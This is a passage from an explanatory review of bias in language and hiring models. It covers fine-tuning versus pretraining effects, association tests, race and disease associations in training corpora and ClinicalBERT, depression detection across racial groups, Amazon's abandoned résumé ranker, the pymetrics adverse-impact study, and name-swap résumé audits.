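The fine-tuning data predicted the gaps much better than the pretrained model's bias did. When women's share of an occupation's biographies was 10% higher, the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's was 6.5% higher. A reduction in the pretrained model's bias as large as debiasing achieved for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. In comment moderation, when the toxic share of an identity term's mentions was 10% higher, the false positive rate was 6.3% higher. A large increase in the pretrained model's negative associations with the term corresponded to a 3.7%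 rise in that rate.

These are correlations, and changing the fine-tuning data did not have the effect they suggest. Steed and colleagues balanced women and men within each occupation, and the gaps barely changed. This seems to conflict with Orgad and colleagues, who greatly weakened the link between the gaps and women's share of each occupation by discarding biographies. One likely reason is that Steed and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns, so the classifier could not use "she" as evidence against "surgeon" even before the data were balanced.

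Pretraining mattered more when the fine-tuning data contained no information about a group. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment with an identity term from the toxicity data, a model without pretraining lost its old pattern of bias, but pretrained RoBERTa kept most of it. They suspect that RoBERTa had learned from the web that "gay" is often an insult. A developer who deletes a sensitive word from a small dataset may leave the model to rely on what it learned about that word during pretraining.

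Some debiasing survives fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) fine-tuned a model on one task with a method that penalised bias, then fine-tuned it on another task without that method, and still found less bias. Steed and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, since the first round of fine-tuning can overwrite part of what the model learned in pretraining.

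All of these experiments used models that developers fine-tune on a task dataset. A company that only writes instructions for a chatbot has no fine-tuning data of its own to outweigh earlier associations, so the finding that fine-tuning dominates does not apply to that case.

### Association scores and behaviour on a task

If association tests measure something that matters in practice, a model with a lower score should treat women and men more equally on a real task. Orgad and colleagues tested this with CEAT, a version of WEAT for models whose word representations depend on context. They fine-tuned many versions of RoBERTa, some on balanced or otherwise altered data, and compared each version's CEAT score with its bias on the task.

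On the occupation task, CEAT explained only 4% of the variation in how closely the gaps followed women's share of each occupation. Its effect size was 0.22 for both the ordinary model and the one trained on a balanced subset of biographies, although the balanced model was much less biased on the task. CEAT explained 25% of the variation in the WinoBias performance gap, but this fell to under 1% after the team retrained the models' final layers. Goldfarb-Tarrant and others had already found no reliable relationship between association scores and task bias in older word embeddings.

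Not every internal measure fails in this way. Orgad and colleagues also measured how easily a second program could infer gender from the model's representations of the task's own text. This measure explained 82% of the variation in the WinoBias gap, but only 5% of the variation in the occupation measure, for which CEAT had explained 4%.

For occupations, measuring how easily gender could be extracted from a model was mainly useful for showing which debiasing methods were superficial. Gender was hardest to extract from the model trained on biographies without names and gendered words, and that model changed least when its final layer was retrained on the original data. Gender was easier to extract from the model trained on a balanced subset, and most of that model's bias returned after retraining.

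### Associations that do not show in the output

BBQ does not detect preferences too weak to change a model's answer. Parrish and colleagues designed it this way to measure only bias that reaches the user. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) argue in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* that such tests understate the associations a model has learned. They studied three small open models, Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma 2.

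They first recorded each model's internal activity for sentences by self-described experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and by novices. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction for expertise in the model's internal representation, which they could use to calculate an expertise score for any user. To check that the direction affected behaviour, they raised or lowered the model's activity along it. Higher values made the answers harder to read, as if the model were addressing an expert. In a hiring task with 111 résumés, lowering the value cut the share of candidates the smaller Gemma model would hire from 50% to 25%, and raising it increased the share to 75%.

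Fuentes and Mueller then added phrases such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income" to 2,000 work-related questions. The expertise scores varied with these descriptions, but the reading level of the answers hardly changed with gender or race. It did change with income, so the behavioural test could detect some differences. In the hiring task, expertise scores again differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

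The evidence for hidden gender bias is weaker than this summary suggests. The differences by gender and race in the questions experiment were not significant, according to a caption in the paper. The scores also did not always follow familiar stereotypes, since low-income, Black and Hispanic users had high expertise scores in the larger Gemma model. In Llama, rejected job candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so that model's direction may not represent competence as an employer would understand it.

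An internal difference that never affects an answer does no direct harm to a user, but it could start to matter after further training. When Orgad and colleagues retrained a single layer, the old gaps returned. After fine-tuning a model that has passed a bias test, an employer should therefore test it again, on the task it will perform.

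## Health text: race and disease in web data, and signs of depression in posts

The experiments on gender showed that rewriting a training corpus can change a model's associations, but a model may not simply repeat the counts in its text. Health is a good area for checking this because official statistics record how common many diseases are in each group, so researchers can compare the text, the model and the real world.

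### Counting diseases near racial terms

Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, searched for mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama-Data-1T, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model. The dataset contains 1.2 trillion tokens from web pages, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. In the main analysis, they counted a co-occurrence whenever a term for a race or gender appeared within 50 words of a disease mention.

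Only 8.23% of disease mentions had a racial term that close, while 43.27% had a gender term. The table shows which groups the racial terms referred to.

| Group | Share of racial terms near diseases | Share of US population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37.66% | 57.84% | 0.65 |
| Black | 45.70% | 12.05% | 3.79 |
| Hispanic | 7.89% | 18.73% | 0.42 |
| Asian | 5.58% | 5.92% | 0.94 |
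| Native American | 2.31% | 0.68% | 3.40 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.86% | 0.19% | 4.53 |

The ratio for Black people is probably too high, because the count includes "black" as a colour and misses White people whose race the text doesn't state.

They then compared the text with real patient statistics and with cases that GPT-4 had generated for each disease in an earlier study by Zack and others. Relative to real patients, the text over-represented Black people for every disease except hepatitis B. The GPT-4 cases did so even more, most of all for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV/AIDS, lupus and sarcoidosis. They also greatly over-represented Asian people among hepatitis B patients, while the text over-represented them only slightly.

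Tuberculosis does not fit this pattern, because GPT-4 over-represented Hispanic people even though the text under-represented them. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a few passages, or connect a group to a disease indirectly, for example through poverty. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 learned from different text, since OpenAI has not published its training data.

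### Text, models and real disease rates

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, avoided that uncertainty by testing the Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte English corpus. They counted how often names of 89 diseases appeared in the Pile near terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders, using windows of 50, 100 and 250 tokens. White terms were the most frequent racial or ethnic terms for 87 of the diseases, and male terms were the most frequent gender terms for 59.

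In RedPajama, terms for Black people had been the most frequent near diseases. The two studies shared several researchers but used different corpora, diseases and text windows, any of which could explain the disagreement. Neither study's method could distinguish a White patient from "white blood cells", because software that might have done this was too slow for a corpus of this size. A finding about which group a corpus mentions most often near diseases therefore needs to be confirmed with a second word list or corpus.

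To measure a model's associations, Chen and colleagues used ten template sentences, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America". They averaged the scores that the model gave each group and ranked the groups. Comparable US disease rates were available for only 15 of the diseases. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

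Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. The table gives the figures for diabetes, including the ranking by Llama 3, a larger model also trained on other text.

| Group | Mentions near diabetes in the Pile | Rank in the Pile | Cases per 10,000 people | Rank by rate | Rank in Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 129,358 | 1 | 860 | 5 | 2 |
| Black | 73,293 | 2 | 1,310 | 3 | 3 |
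| Asian | 28,723 | 3 | 1,140 | 4 | 1 |
| Hispanic | 24,370 | 4 | 1,320 | 2 | 5 |
| Indigenous | 13,062 | 5 | 2,350 | 1 | 4 |

Five groups make ten pairs. Only one pair, Black and Asian, is in the same order in the Pile as in the real rates, so tau is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. For Llama 3 and the real rates, tau is −0.6.

Across all 15 diseases, the rankings by Pythia and Mamba had a tau near zero with the real rates. The models' rankings usually matched the Pile better, especially for gender, but the match was far from close. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that the models' scores align with the corpus, but in their results they call the agreement on the top racial group "generally poor". The models ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost every disease, while the Pile ranked Indigenous people second to last for 86 of the 89 diseases. The match was no better for diseases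 that the Pile mentioned more often.

Comparing mentions with real rates has a weakness, because the number of mentions depends on a group's size and a rate does not. Multiplying the diabetes rates by the population shares in the first table gives White people about 50% of cases in these five groups, close to their 48% of mentions. The larger errors are for Hispanic people, who make up 25% of cases but 9% of mentions, and Black people, who make up 16% of cases but 27% of mentions. These figures are approximate because the rates are adjusted for age. The template has the same problem, since a model that completed "diabetes patients are usually" with "White" would be right but score badly against the rates.

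Llama 3 ranked Asian people first and Hispanic people last for all 15 diseases, although Asian people had the lowest real rate for 11 of them. It also ranked women above men every time. Because the ranking hardly changes with the disease, it probably reflects how the model scores the group words in such sentences generally. Subtracting each word's general probability, as Steed and colleagues did with pronouns, would help separate this effect from the model's associations between groups and particular diseases.

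Later training and the language of the prompt also changed the rankings. The original Mistral model put Black people first for 51 of the 89 diseases in English. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it did so for two and put White people first for the other 87. In French, both versions put White people first for every disease. No model, including those further trained on medical text, had a tau above 0.35 with the real rates in any language.

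### ClinicalBERT and its hospital notes

ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT further pretrained on a single Boston hospital's notes from 2001 to 2012. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) checks whether the model's associations match the words in those notes.

Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, such as "The [group] patient became [blank] when attempts were made to reposition them", and inserted eight combinations of race and gender. For words about behaviour, the score is

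log P(word | group) − log P(word | White man)

A positive score means that the model gives the word a higher probability for that group. Soetan then compared how often the word appeared in that racial group's notes and in White patients' notes. If the score and the difference in frequency had the same sign, the finding counted as a "reflection" of the data. Otherwise, it counted as a "contradiction".

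The word "refused" occurred 15.38 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.75 times in White patients' notes, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man.

| Patients | Significant findings | Reflections | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Hispanic | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Asian | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 32 | 11 | 21 |

A contradiction between the model's probabilities and the word frequencies in each group's notes is evidence against the simplest causal explanation, that the model copies those frequencies. It also suggests that balancing the frequencies would not help. If a developer removed "refused" from Black patients' notes until it was as rare as in White patients' notes, the change would probably either have no effect or lower the model's probability of "refused" for Black patients, which is already too low.

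Soetan concludes that most of the bias comes from the model rather than its training data. This goes too far, because BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia before it was trained on the notes. That earlier text may explain why the model contradicts the notes.

The frequencies are also a problem because Soetan identified patients' race from admission records, which were not in ClinicalBERT's training data. The model could learn to connect "Black" with "refused" only from passages that state a patient's race, and these may be rare. A fairer comparison would count only the words in those passages.

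The counts also seem small. The rates for Black patients are all multiples of about 0.77 per 10,000, which suggests a sample of roughly 13,000 words. "Agitated" would then have occurred only six times. Its rate was almost the same for Black patients (4.62) as for White patients (4.38), but the method uses only the sign of the difference, so the model's lower probability for Black patients counts as a contradiction.

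If the model's associations were unrelated to the notes, about half of the 32 findings would be contradictions by chance, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur about 11% of the time. The result for Black patients, 12 of 15, is harder to attribute to luck, but Soetan lists only 17 of the 32 findings individually, so readers cannot check the total. The audit is better evidence that word frequencies are a poor guide to this model's associations than that the model reverses them.

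Such associations may also predict the model's performance poorly. According to *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, Xie and others found little bias inside ClinicalBERT but differences between groups when they applied it to real patient data.

### Signs of depression that depend on race

Software that screens for depression often analyses what people write about themselves, so a group's share of authors matters more than its share of mentions. Many studies have found that people with depression use "I", "me" and "my" more often. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether this is true of both Black and White Americans.

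The study began with 2,179 people who had shared their Facebook posts and completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depression severity from 0 to 27. After the researchers excluded people who had written fewer than 300 words, only 438 Black participants remained. They then matched Black and White participants by age band and gender, which left 868 people, half of them Black. The median word count was about 12,600 for Black participants and 14,300 for White participants.

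White participants used "I" more often the more severe their depression was. This pattern did not appear in Black participants, who used the word more overall, whether or not they were depressed. The researchers also examined 23 groups of related words about negative emotions. Five were associated with depression only in White participants: feeling like an outsider, being an anxious outsider, self-criticism, worthlessness and despair.

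Rai and colleagues then trained a separate model on each group's posts to predict PHQ-9 scores, and tested both models on people from each group whose posts they had not used in training. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Training posts | Features | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Words, phrases and topics | 0.392 | 0.132 |
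| Black | Words, phrases and topics | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| White | BERT representations | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| Black | BERT representations | 0.161 | 0.058 |

Training on Black participants' own posts did not improve predictions for them. With about 434 people in each group, these correlations have a margin of error of about 0.09, so 0.126 and 0.132 are effectively equal. The gap between either figure and 0.392 is much too large to be due to chance.

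Label bias is an unlikely explanation. If the PHQ-9 measured depression less accurately in Black people, even a good model would appear to fail, but Rai and colleagues cite two studies in which the questionnaire worked similarly across racial groups.

### Why more posts may not help

A model can learn only from the features its developers give it. Suppose people in group A use "I" more often as their depression worsens, while in group B the word has no relation to depression. A model trained on 400 people from group B may find a slight relationship by chance. With 40,000 people, it will find almost none and will predict nearly the same depression score for everyone. The extra data make the model more accurate about the word "I" but no better at recognising who is depressed.

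In Rolf and colleagues' formula, this error is part of the constant δ, which more data cannot reduce. Reducing it requires different features. For depression, these might be other kinds of words, or the tone and speed of speech, which written posts do not contain.

Training on Black participants' posts could still correct one error. Because Black participants used "I" more overall, a model trained on White participants' posts might overestimate Black participants' depression. The correlations in the table would not show the correction, since shifting every prediction by the same amount does not change a correlation.

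The features may not have been the only problem. The models built on words, phrases and topics used more than 2,000 features but learned from only a few hundred people, and Rai told Penn Medicine that recognising depression in Black people might simply require more data. Training on gradually larger samples would test this. If the correlation kept rising, the models needed more data, but if it levelled off near 0.13, they needed better features. Guntuku, another of the researchers, told Penn LDI, a health economics institute, that the exact reason is unknown and could include differences in how people use social media.

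Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, notes that the models trained on Black participants' posts predicted White participants' scores better than Black participants' scores, which the proposed explanations don't account for. In samples of this size, however, chance could easily produce that difference. Wang's stronger objection is that Rai and colleagues used BERT's representations without fine-tuning BERT itself, which usually gives worse results. A better model might still find signs of depression in the same posts.

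Facebook posts may also be the wrong place to look for signs of depression. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that people who face both racism and stigma about mental illness have good reason not to discuss depression in public. Private messages or therapy sessions might contain signs that Facebook posts do not. In *Mining social media to learn how race influences depression descriptions*, its summary of the study, the US National Institutes of Health calls for more inclusive datasets. Such datasets would be more useful if they included more kinds of conversation as well as more people.

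### Screening with newer language models

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, used interview transcripts instead of public posts. They fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, a model already trained on text about mental health, and compared it with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 given only a few labelled examples in its prompt.

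The fine-tuned model recognised 71% of White participants with depression, 46% of African American ones and none of the Hispanic ones. But only nine African American and three Hispanic participants had depression. A model that could recognise half of all depressed Hispanic people would still miss all three one time in eight.

GPT-4o-mini did best for African American participants. With one example in the prompt, its balanced accuracy was 0.84 for them, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for White participants. This is consistent with De Freitas's suggestion that richer conversations and newer models might reveal more, although the nine cases are too few to confirm it. Adding more examples, or instructions to treat everyone fairly, did not consistently reduce the differences between racial groups.

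The team also tried two ways to make the fine-tuned model fairer. One concentrated training on whichever group had the largest error. This raised the true positive rate to 88% for Hispanic participants and 74% for African American participants, but lowered it to 63% for White participants. Only about a quarter of the Hispanic participants the model flagged had depression.

The other method penalised differences in error between groups and raised the TPR to at least 98% in all three, which nearly satisfies equal opportunity. However, the balanced accuracy implies that the model also flagged about 85% of people without depression. A clinic that judged the screener only by its TPR gap would choose a model that sends almost everyone for further assessment.

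Tests of other medical tasks have given mixed results. The systematic review cites one study in which GPT-4's diagnoses were about equally accurate across racial groups, and another in which it recommended advanced imaging less often for under-represented ones. Junias and colleagues cite Omar and others (2025), who found that language models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Recommending too much care can harm patients, as can recommending too little, because unnecessary procedures carry risks.

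The language of a message can also affect the advice a model gives. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that ChatGPT-4o rated the depression in a friend's message almost equally in English (68.2) and Chinese (66.7). But its average rating for how likely it was to recommend a therapist was 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese.

Patients invented by a language model may be a poor substitute when a developer has few real examples from a group. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared simulated patients with a US health survey, using the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire with a maximum score of 24. For every group with survey data, the simulated patients scored 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. Race, gender identity, income and relationship status together accounted for about 70% of the variation in the simulated patients' average scores,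 while the choice of model accounted for 1.5%, so switching to another of the tested models would probably not solve the problem.

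## Hiring tools trained on past applicants and employees: Amazon and pymetrics

A company that wants software to screen job applicants can usually train it on data about its past applicants or current employees. The developer uses some of these people as positive examples, and the model gives higher scores to new applicants who resemble them. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that such a tool is almost certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

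How this happens depends on what the model compares the positive examples with. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied to a company, and half of the women's résumés contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The company hired 10% of the men.

| Positive examples | Comparison group | Positive examples with "women's" | Comparison group with "women's" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires, with 10% of women hired | Rejected applicants | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
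| Hires, with 5% of women hired | Rejected applicants | 5.6% | 10.4% | 0.5 |
| Hires, with 10% of women hired | General pool, half of them women | 10% | 25% | 0.4 |

When the ratio is below 1, the word counts against an applicant. In the first row women are scarce, but the word is equally rare among hires and rejected applicants, so the model does not learn to penalise it. In the second row the company's unequal hiring produces the penalty, and label bias is a likely explanation. In the last row the company hired women and men at the same rate, and the penalty arises only because women made up a smaller share of its applicants than of the general pool.

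### Amazon's abandoned résumé ranker

The best-known example is a tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article, describes the tool based on interviews with five anonymous people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. The résumés used for training covered ten years and came mostly from men.

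By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool's ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of two unnamed all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", and gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing various programming languages. A term that appears on nearly every résumé cannot help a model rank them, so differences in wording can affect the ranking more.

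Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but the sources told Dastin that the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. The biography experiments by De-Arteaga and colleagues support this concern, since their classifiers could still predict gender after the researchers had removed names and pronouns. Few reviewers would think to look for a proxy such as "executed", which is less obvious than a college name.

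Gender bias may not have been the main reason the project ended. According to the sources, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017 after executives lost hope in the project. It kept a much reduced version for simple tasks such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. One source said a new team was working on automated screening with a focus on diversity.

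Amazon declined to discuss the technology's problems but said that its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) presented this statement as disputing the report that recruiters had used the recommendations. The sources had claimed only that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Dastin notes that Amazon did not deny that recruiters had looked at them.

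Little else is on record, and the Reuters article contains no selection rates, no count of women's résumés and no estimate of how much the word "women's" lowered a score. It also leaves unclear whether the models compared hired applicants with rejected ones or learned from all past résumés, so any row of the table with a penalty could describe what happened. The case is reasonable evidence that a résumé model can penalise proxies for gender, but weak evidence that the scarcity of women's résumés was the cause, because unequal hiring in the past could have had the same effect.

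### How pymetrics built and tested its models

Employers and software vendors seldom release data that would settle such questions. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, which draws on a study of 18 vendors, reports that the industry rarely discloses its methods or how it tries to avoid bias. The largest exception is pymetrics, which gave Bommasani and colleagues records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the agreement, the company could review the paper before publication and remove confidential information, but could not veto the findings.

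The pymetrics models analyse how applicants play 12 or 16 online games, rather than text. The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability. The case is still useful for understanding résumé software because pymetrics also trained its models on a company's existing staff, and because results from hiring tools in use are rarely available.

For each model, the positive examples were at least 50 current employees in the role, and the negative examples were random profiles from pymetrics' database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, because a typical position attracted about 2,400 applications, too many for recruiters to read them all.

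Comparing employees with a wider pool resembles the last row of the table above, so the make-up of the workforce could affect the scores if groups tend to play the games differently. Some evidence suggests they do. In 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues audited the company's software and examined one client's data in detail for *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Of the 64 measurements of gameplay, 19 differed significantly between women and men in one statistical test and 30 did in another. Many also differed between racial groups. Because the number of employees is small, the make-up of the group also depends partly on chance. If 4% of a company's staff were Black, a random group of 50 employees would contain two Black people on average, and about one group in eight would contain none.

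To prevent biased results, the company excluded race and gender from its models' inputs. Its data scientists also tested each model before release on a separate set of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each racial and gender group. They searched for a combination of measurements that predicted well and kept every impact ratio above 0.8. If they found none, they did not release a model.

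The auditors tried to defeat this process with manipulated employee data, but the code always either corrected the bias or failed to produce a model that passed the test. They concluded that pymetrics had implemented its procedure correctly. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, and several of its employees co-authored the paper, though the paper states that they did not write or alter the audit's results. The agreed scope excluded some important questions, including whether the games predict job performance and whether released models treated real applicants fairly.

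### Pooled and per-position results

The pooled selection rates, 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, pass the four-fifths rule. But after correcting for chance results, Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%).

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains how pooling can hide such gaps. Its example is a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The table below adds invented numbers to this example and compares it with a case where Black applicants do worse in both positions.

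| Case | Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate / White rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite gaps | Warehouse | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.17 |
| Opposite gaps | Finance | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 0.63 |
| Different choices of job | Easier position | 900 of 1,500 (60%) | 720 of 900 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Different choices of job | Harder position | 150 of 500 (30%) | 440 of 1,100 (40%) | 0.75 |
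| Either case, pooled | Both | 1,050 of 2,000 (52.5%) | 1,160 of 2,000 (58%) | 0.91 |

Both cases give the same pooled rates, which are close to the real ones. In the warehouse and finance case, an advantage in one job offsets a disadvantage in the other. In the other case, three-quarters of the Black applicants choose the position with the higher recommendation rate, which raises their overall rate enough to hide the gap in each position. Positions with no gap can also shrink the pooled gap. Bommasani and colleagues do not report how much each effect contributed to the pymetrics figures.

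The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants (39,986 applications), and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (The Stanford HAI summary gives 26% as the share of applicants, but in the paper it is the share of applications.) If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group in each of these positions, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. This implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points between the two rates. Adverse impact against Asian applicants was less common, at 5.3% of positions, but the shortfall was larger, at 29,320 applications, because many more Asian people had applied.

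Even pooling similar jobs can hide adverse impact in individual positions. For computer and mathematical occupations, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 16.7% of the positions showed adverse impact.

Unlike Amazon's tool, the pymetrics models showed little gender bias, with adverse impact against women in 1.8% of positions and against men in 0.1%. The result was more worrying when race and gender were considered together, as positions with adverse impact against Black women received 43.8% of Black women's applications. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because each subgroup's rate is compared with the highest subgroup rate, which is more likely to be high by chance when there are many subgroups. The 2020 audit did not cover such combinations.

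Testing each position separately is better for finding discrimination, because a Black applicant whom a model rejects for a finance job gains nothing when another model recommends someone else for a warehouse job. But it requires enough applicants in each position, and more than half of the 1,746 positions had too few applicants who had stated their race to test for adverse impact against Black people. An auditor could combine small positions by measuring the gap within each one and then averaging the gaps. This would remove the distortion caused by which jobs people choose to apply for, although opposite gaps could still cancel out.

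### What could have caused the gaps

pymetrics required every model to pass a four-fifths test before release, so the test group may have differed from the people who later applied. Suppose a model recommends 50% of the White people and 45% of the Black people in the test group, a ratio of 0.90. If White applicants for a particular finance job tend to play the games more like its current staff than the White people in the test group did, the model might recommend 60% of them and still only 45% of the Black applicants. The ratio would then fall to 0.75, below the required 0.80.

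Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues had raised this possibility, since the test group came from people who had applied to pymetrics' earlier clients and had agreed to state their race and gender. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) acknowledges that the applicant pool can strongly affect the results, and describes frequent checks on models in use. The auditors noted the company's statement that it replaced models that failed these checks, but did not examine that process. The later findings suggest that the checks missed some disparities or that pymetrics did not correct them quickly enough. They do not show that the debiasing was useless, because nobody has compared the released models with versions that had not been debiased.

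The study also does not show that the make-up of the workforce caused the gaps. Bommasani and colleagues do not compare adverse impact with the racial make-up of the employees used to train each model. A useful first step would be to check whether models trained on less diverse staff produced lower impact ratios. A stronger test would be to retrain each model on a more balanced group of employees and run both versions on the same applicants, as researchers have done with biographies and online comments.

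Missing data also limits the results. Most applicants had no race on record, although pymetrics had told its auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. One reason may be that employers decided whether pymetrics could collect this information. The gaps left some affected applications uncounted and could make the ratio for any one position too high or too low. The researchers also had no independent measure of how well applicants would do the job, so they could not tell whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well.

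### Rejection by every model

A shared vendor creates another risk for applicants, which is that several employers may reject the same person for the same reason. Bommasani and colleagues measured this by comparing the share of people whom every model rejected with the share expected if the decisions were independent. For one person's applications, the expected probability is

P(rejected everywhere) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

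where s₁ to s_k are the selection rates of the k positions. If three positions select 60%, 50% and 70% of applicants, the probability is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%.

Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, that share would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. That group had only 522 people, so 4% is about 21 of them. The excess was statistically significant overall, but 84% of applicants applied only once and so could not be rejected repeatedly.

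Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application in that period. Some employers also shared the same model, 42 models in all, although few people applied to two employers with the same model. More often, different models probably gave similar weight to the same aspects of play.

Real differences between applicants could also produce this pattern. If some people are less suited to most of the jobs they apply for, even employers who judge them separately will tend to reject the same people. To show that repeated rejection is not normal in hiring, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Kline and others that had sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what would be expected if employers' decisions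 were independent. For groups of four applications, the expected rate was 33.3% and the observed rate was 28.9%.

This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because Kline's team designed the résumés to be equally appealing. The invented applicants differed little in merit, so one would expect employers' decisions to be nearly independent. A better comparison would use real applicants assessed by several unrelated vendors.

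The researchers also asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 models, including models for jobs they had not applied for. The least successful applicant received 52 recommendations. But few people can apply for hundreds of jobs, so the researchers simulated applications to jobs that each person might have considered. An applicant had to apply for 25 of these jobs to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

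Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether repeated rejection by a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whichever algorithms employers use. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and their algorithms rank the candidates at random. One candidate will go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. If they do share one, the second firm hires the second-ranked candidate.

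Hedden and Raghavan's argument concerns who finally gets a job, while the pymetrics data show only who passed the first screening, and many people who pass are not hired. A shared algorithm can still change which people go without work, and they accept that it could exclude a whole group if every available algorithm were extremely biased against one group or another. Under other assumptions, separate algorithms are more likely to exclude a group. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to find when many decisions come from one algorithm. In the pymetrics study, for example, a single vendor's records allowed researchers to check positions at 156 employers.

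## Résumé audits of language models by changing only the name

In the pymetrics data, Black and White applicants differed in more than race, so the gaps could not show whether a model would treat two otherwise identical people differently. A name-swap audit can show this because the auditor submits the same application under different names, so any consistent difference between the decisions must come from the names.

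Economists developed the method to study employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. By the account of Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with distinctively Black names and half as many again, about 9.7%, with distinctively White ones. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is the callback gap:

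callback gap = callback rate for White names − callback rate for Black names

Kline, Rose and Walters found a smaller gap in their applications to 108 companies, data that Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at 2.1 points, while Gao and colleagues give 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer and occupation.

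Auditing a language model is much cheaper than auditing employers, and researchers have done it many times with conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists earlier audits in which models gave Black women the least favourable advice, preferred White to Hispanic applicants, or preferred White women to everyone else.

### Ranking résumés, and how common a name is

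*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models based on Mistral-7B, a small open language model. An embedding model turns a document into a list of numbers, and a recruiter can use it to rank résumés by similarity to a job description.

Wilson and Caliskan used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put a first name typical of Black men, Black women, White men or White women at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which similar numbers of Black and White Americans have. For each job they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to the description, then tested whether the groups were equally represented.

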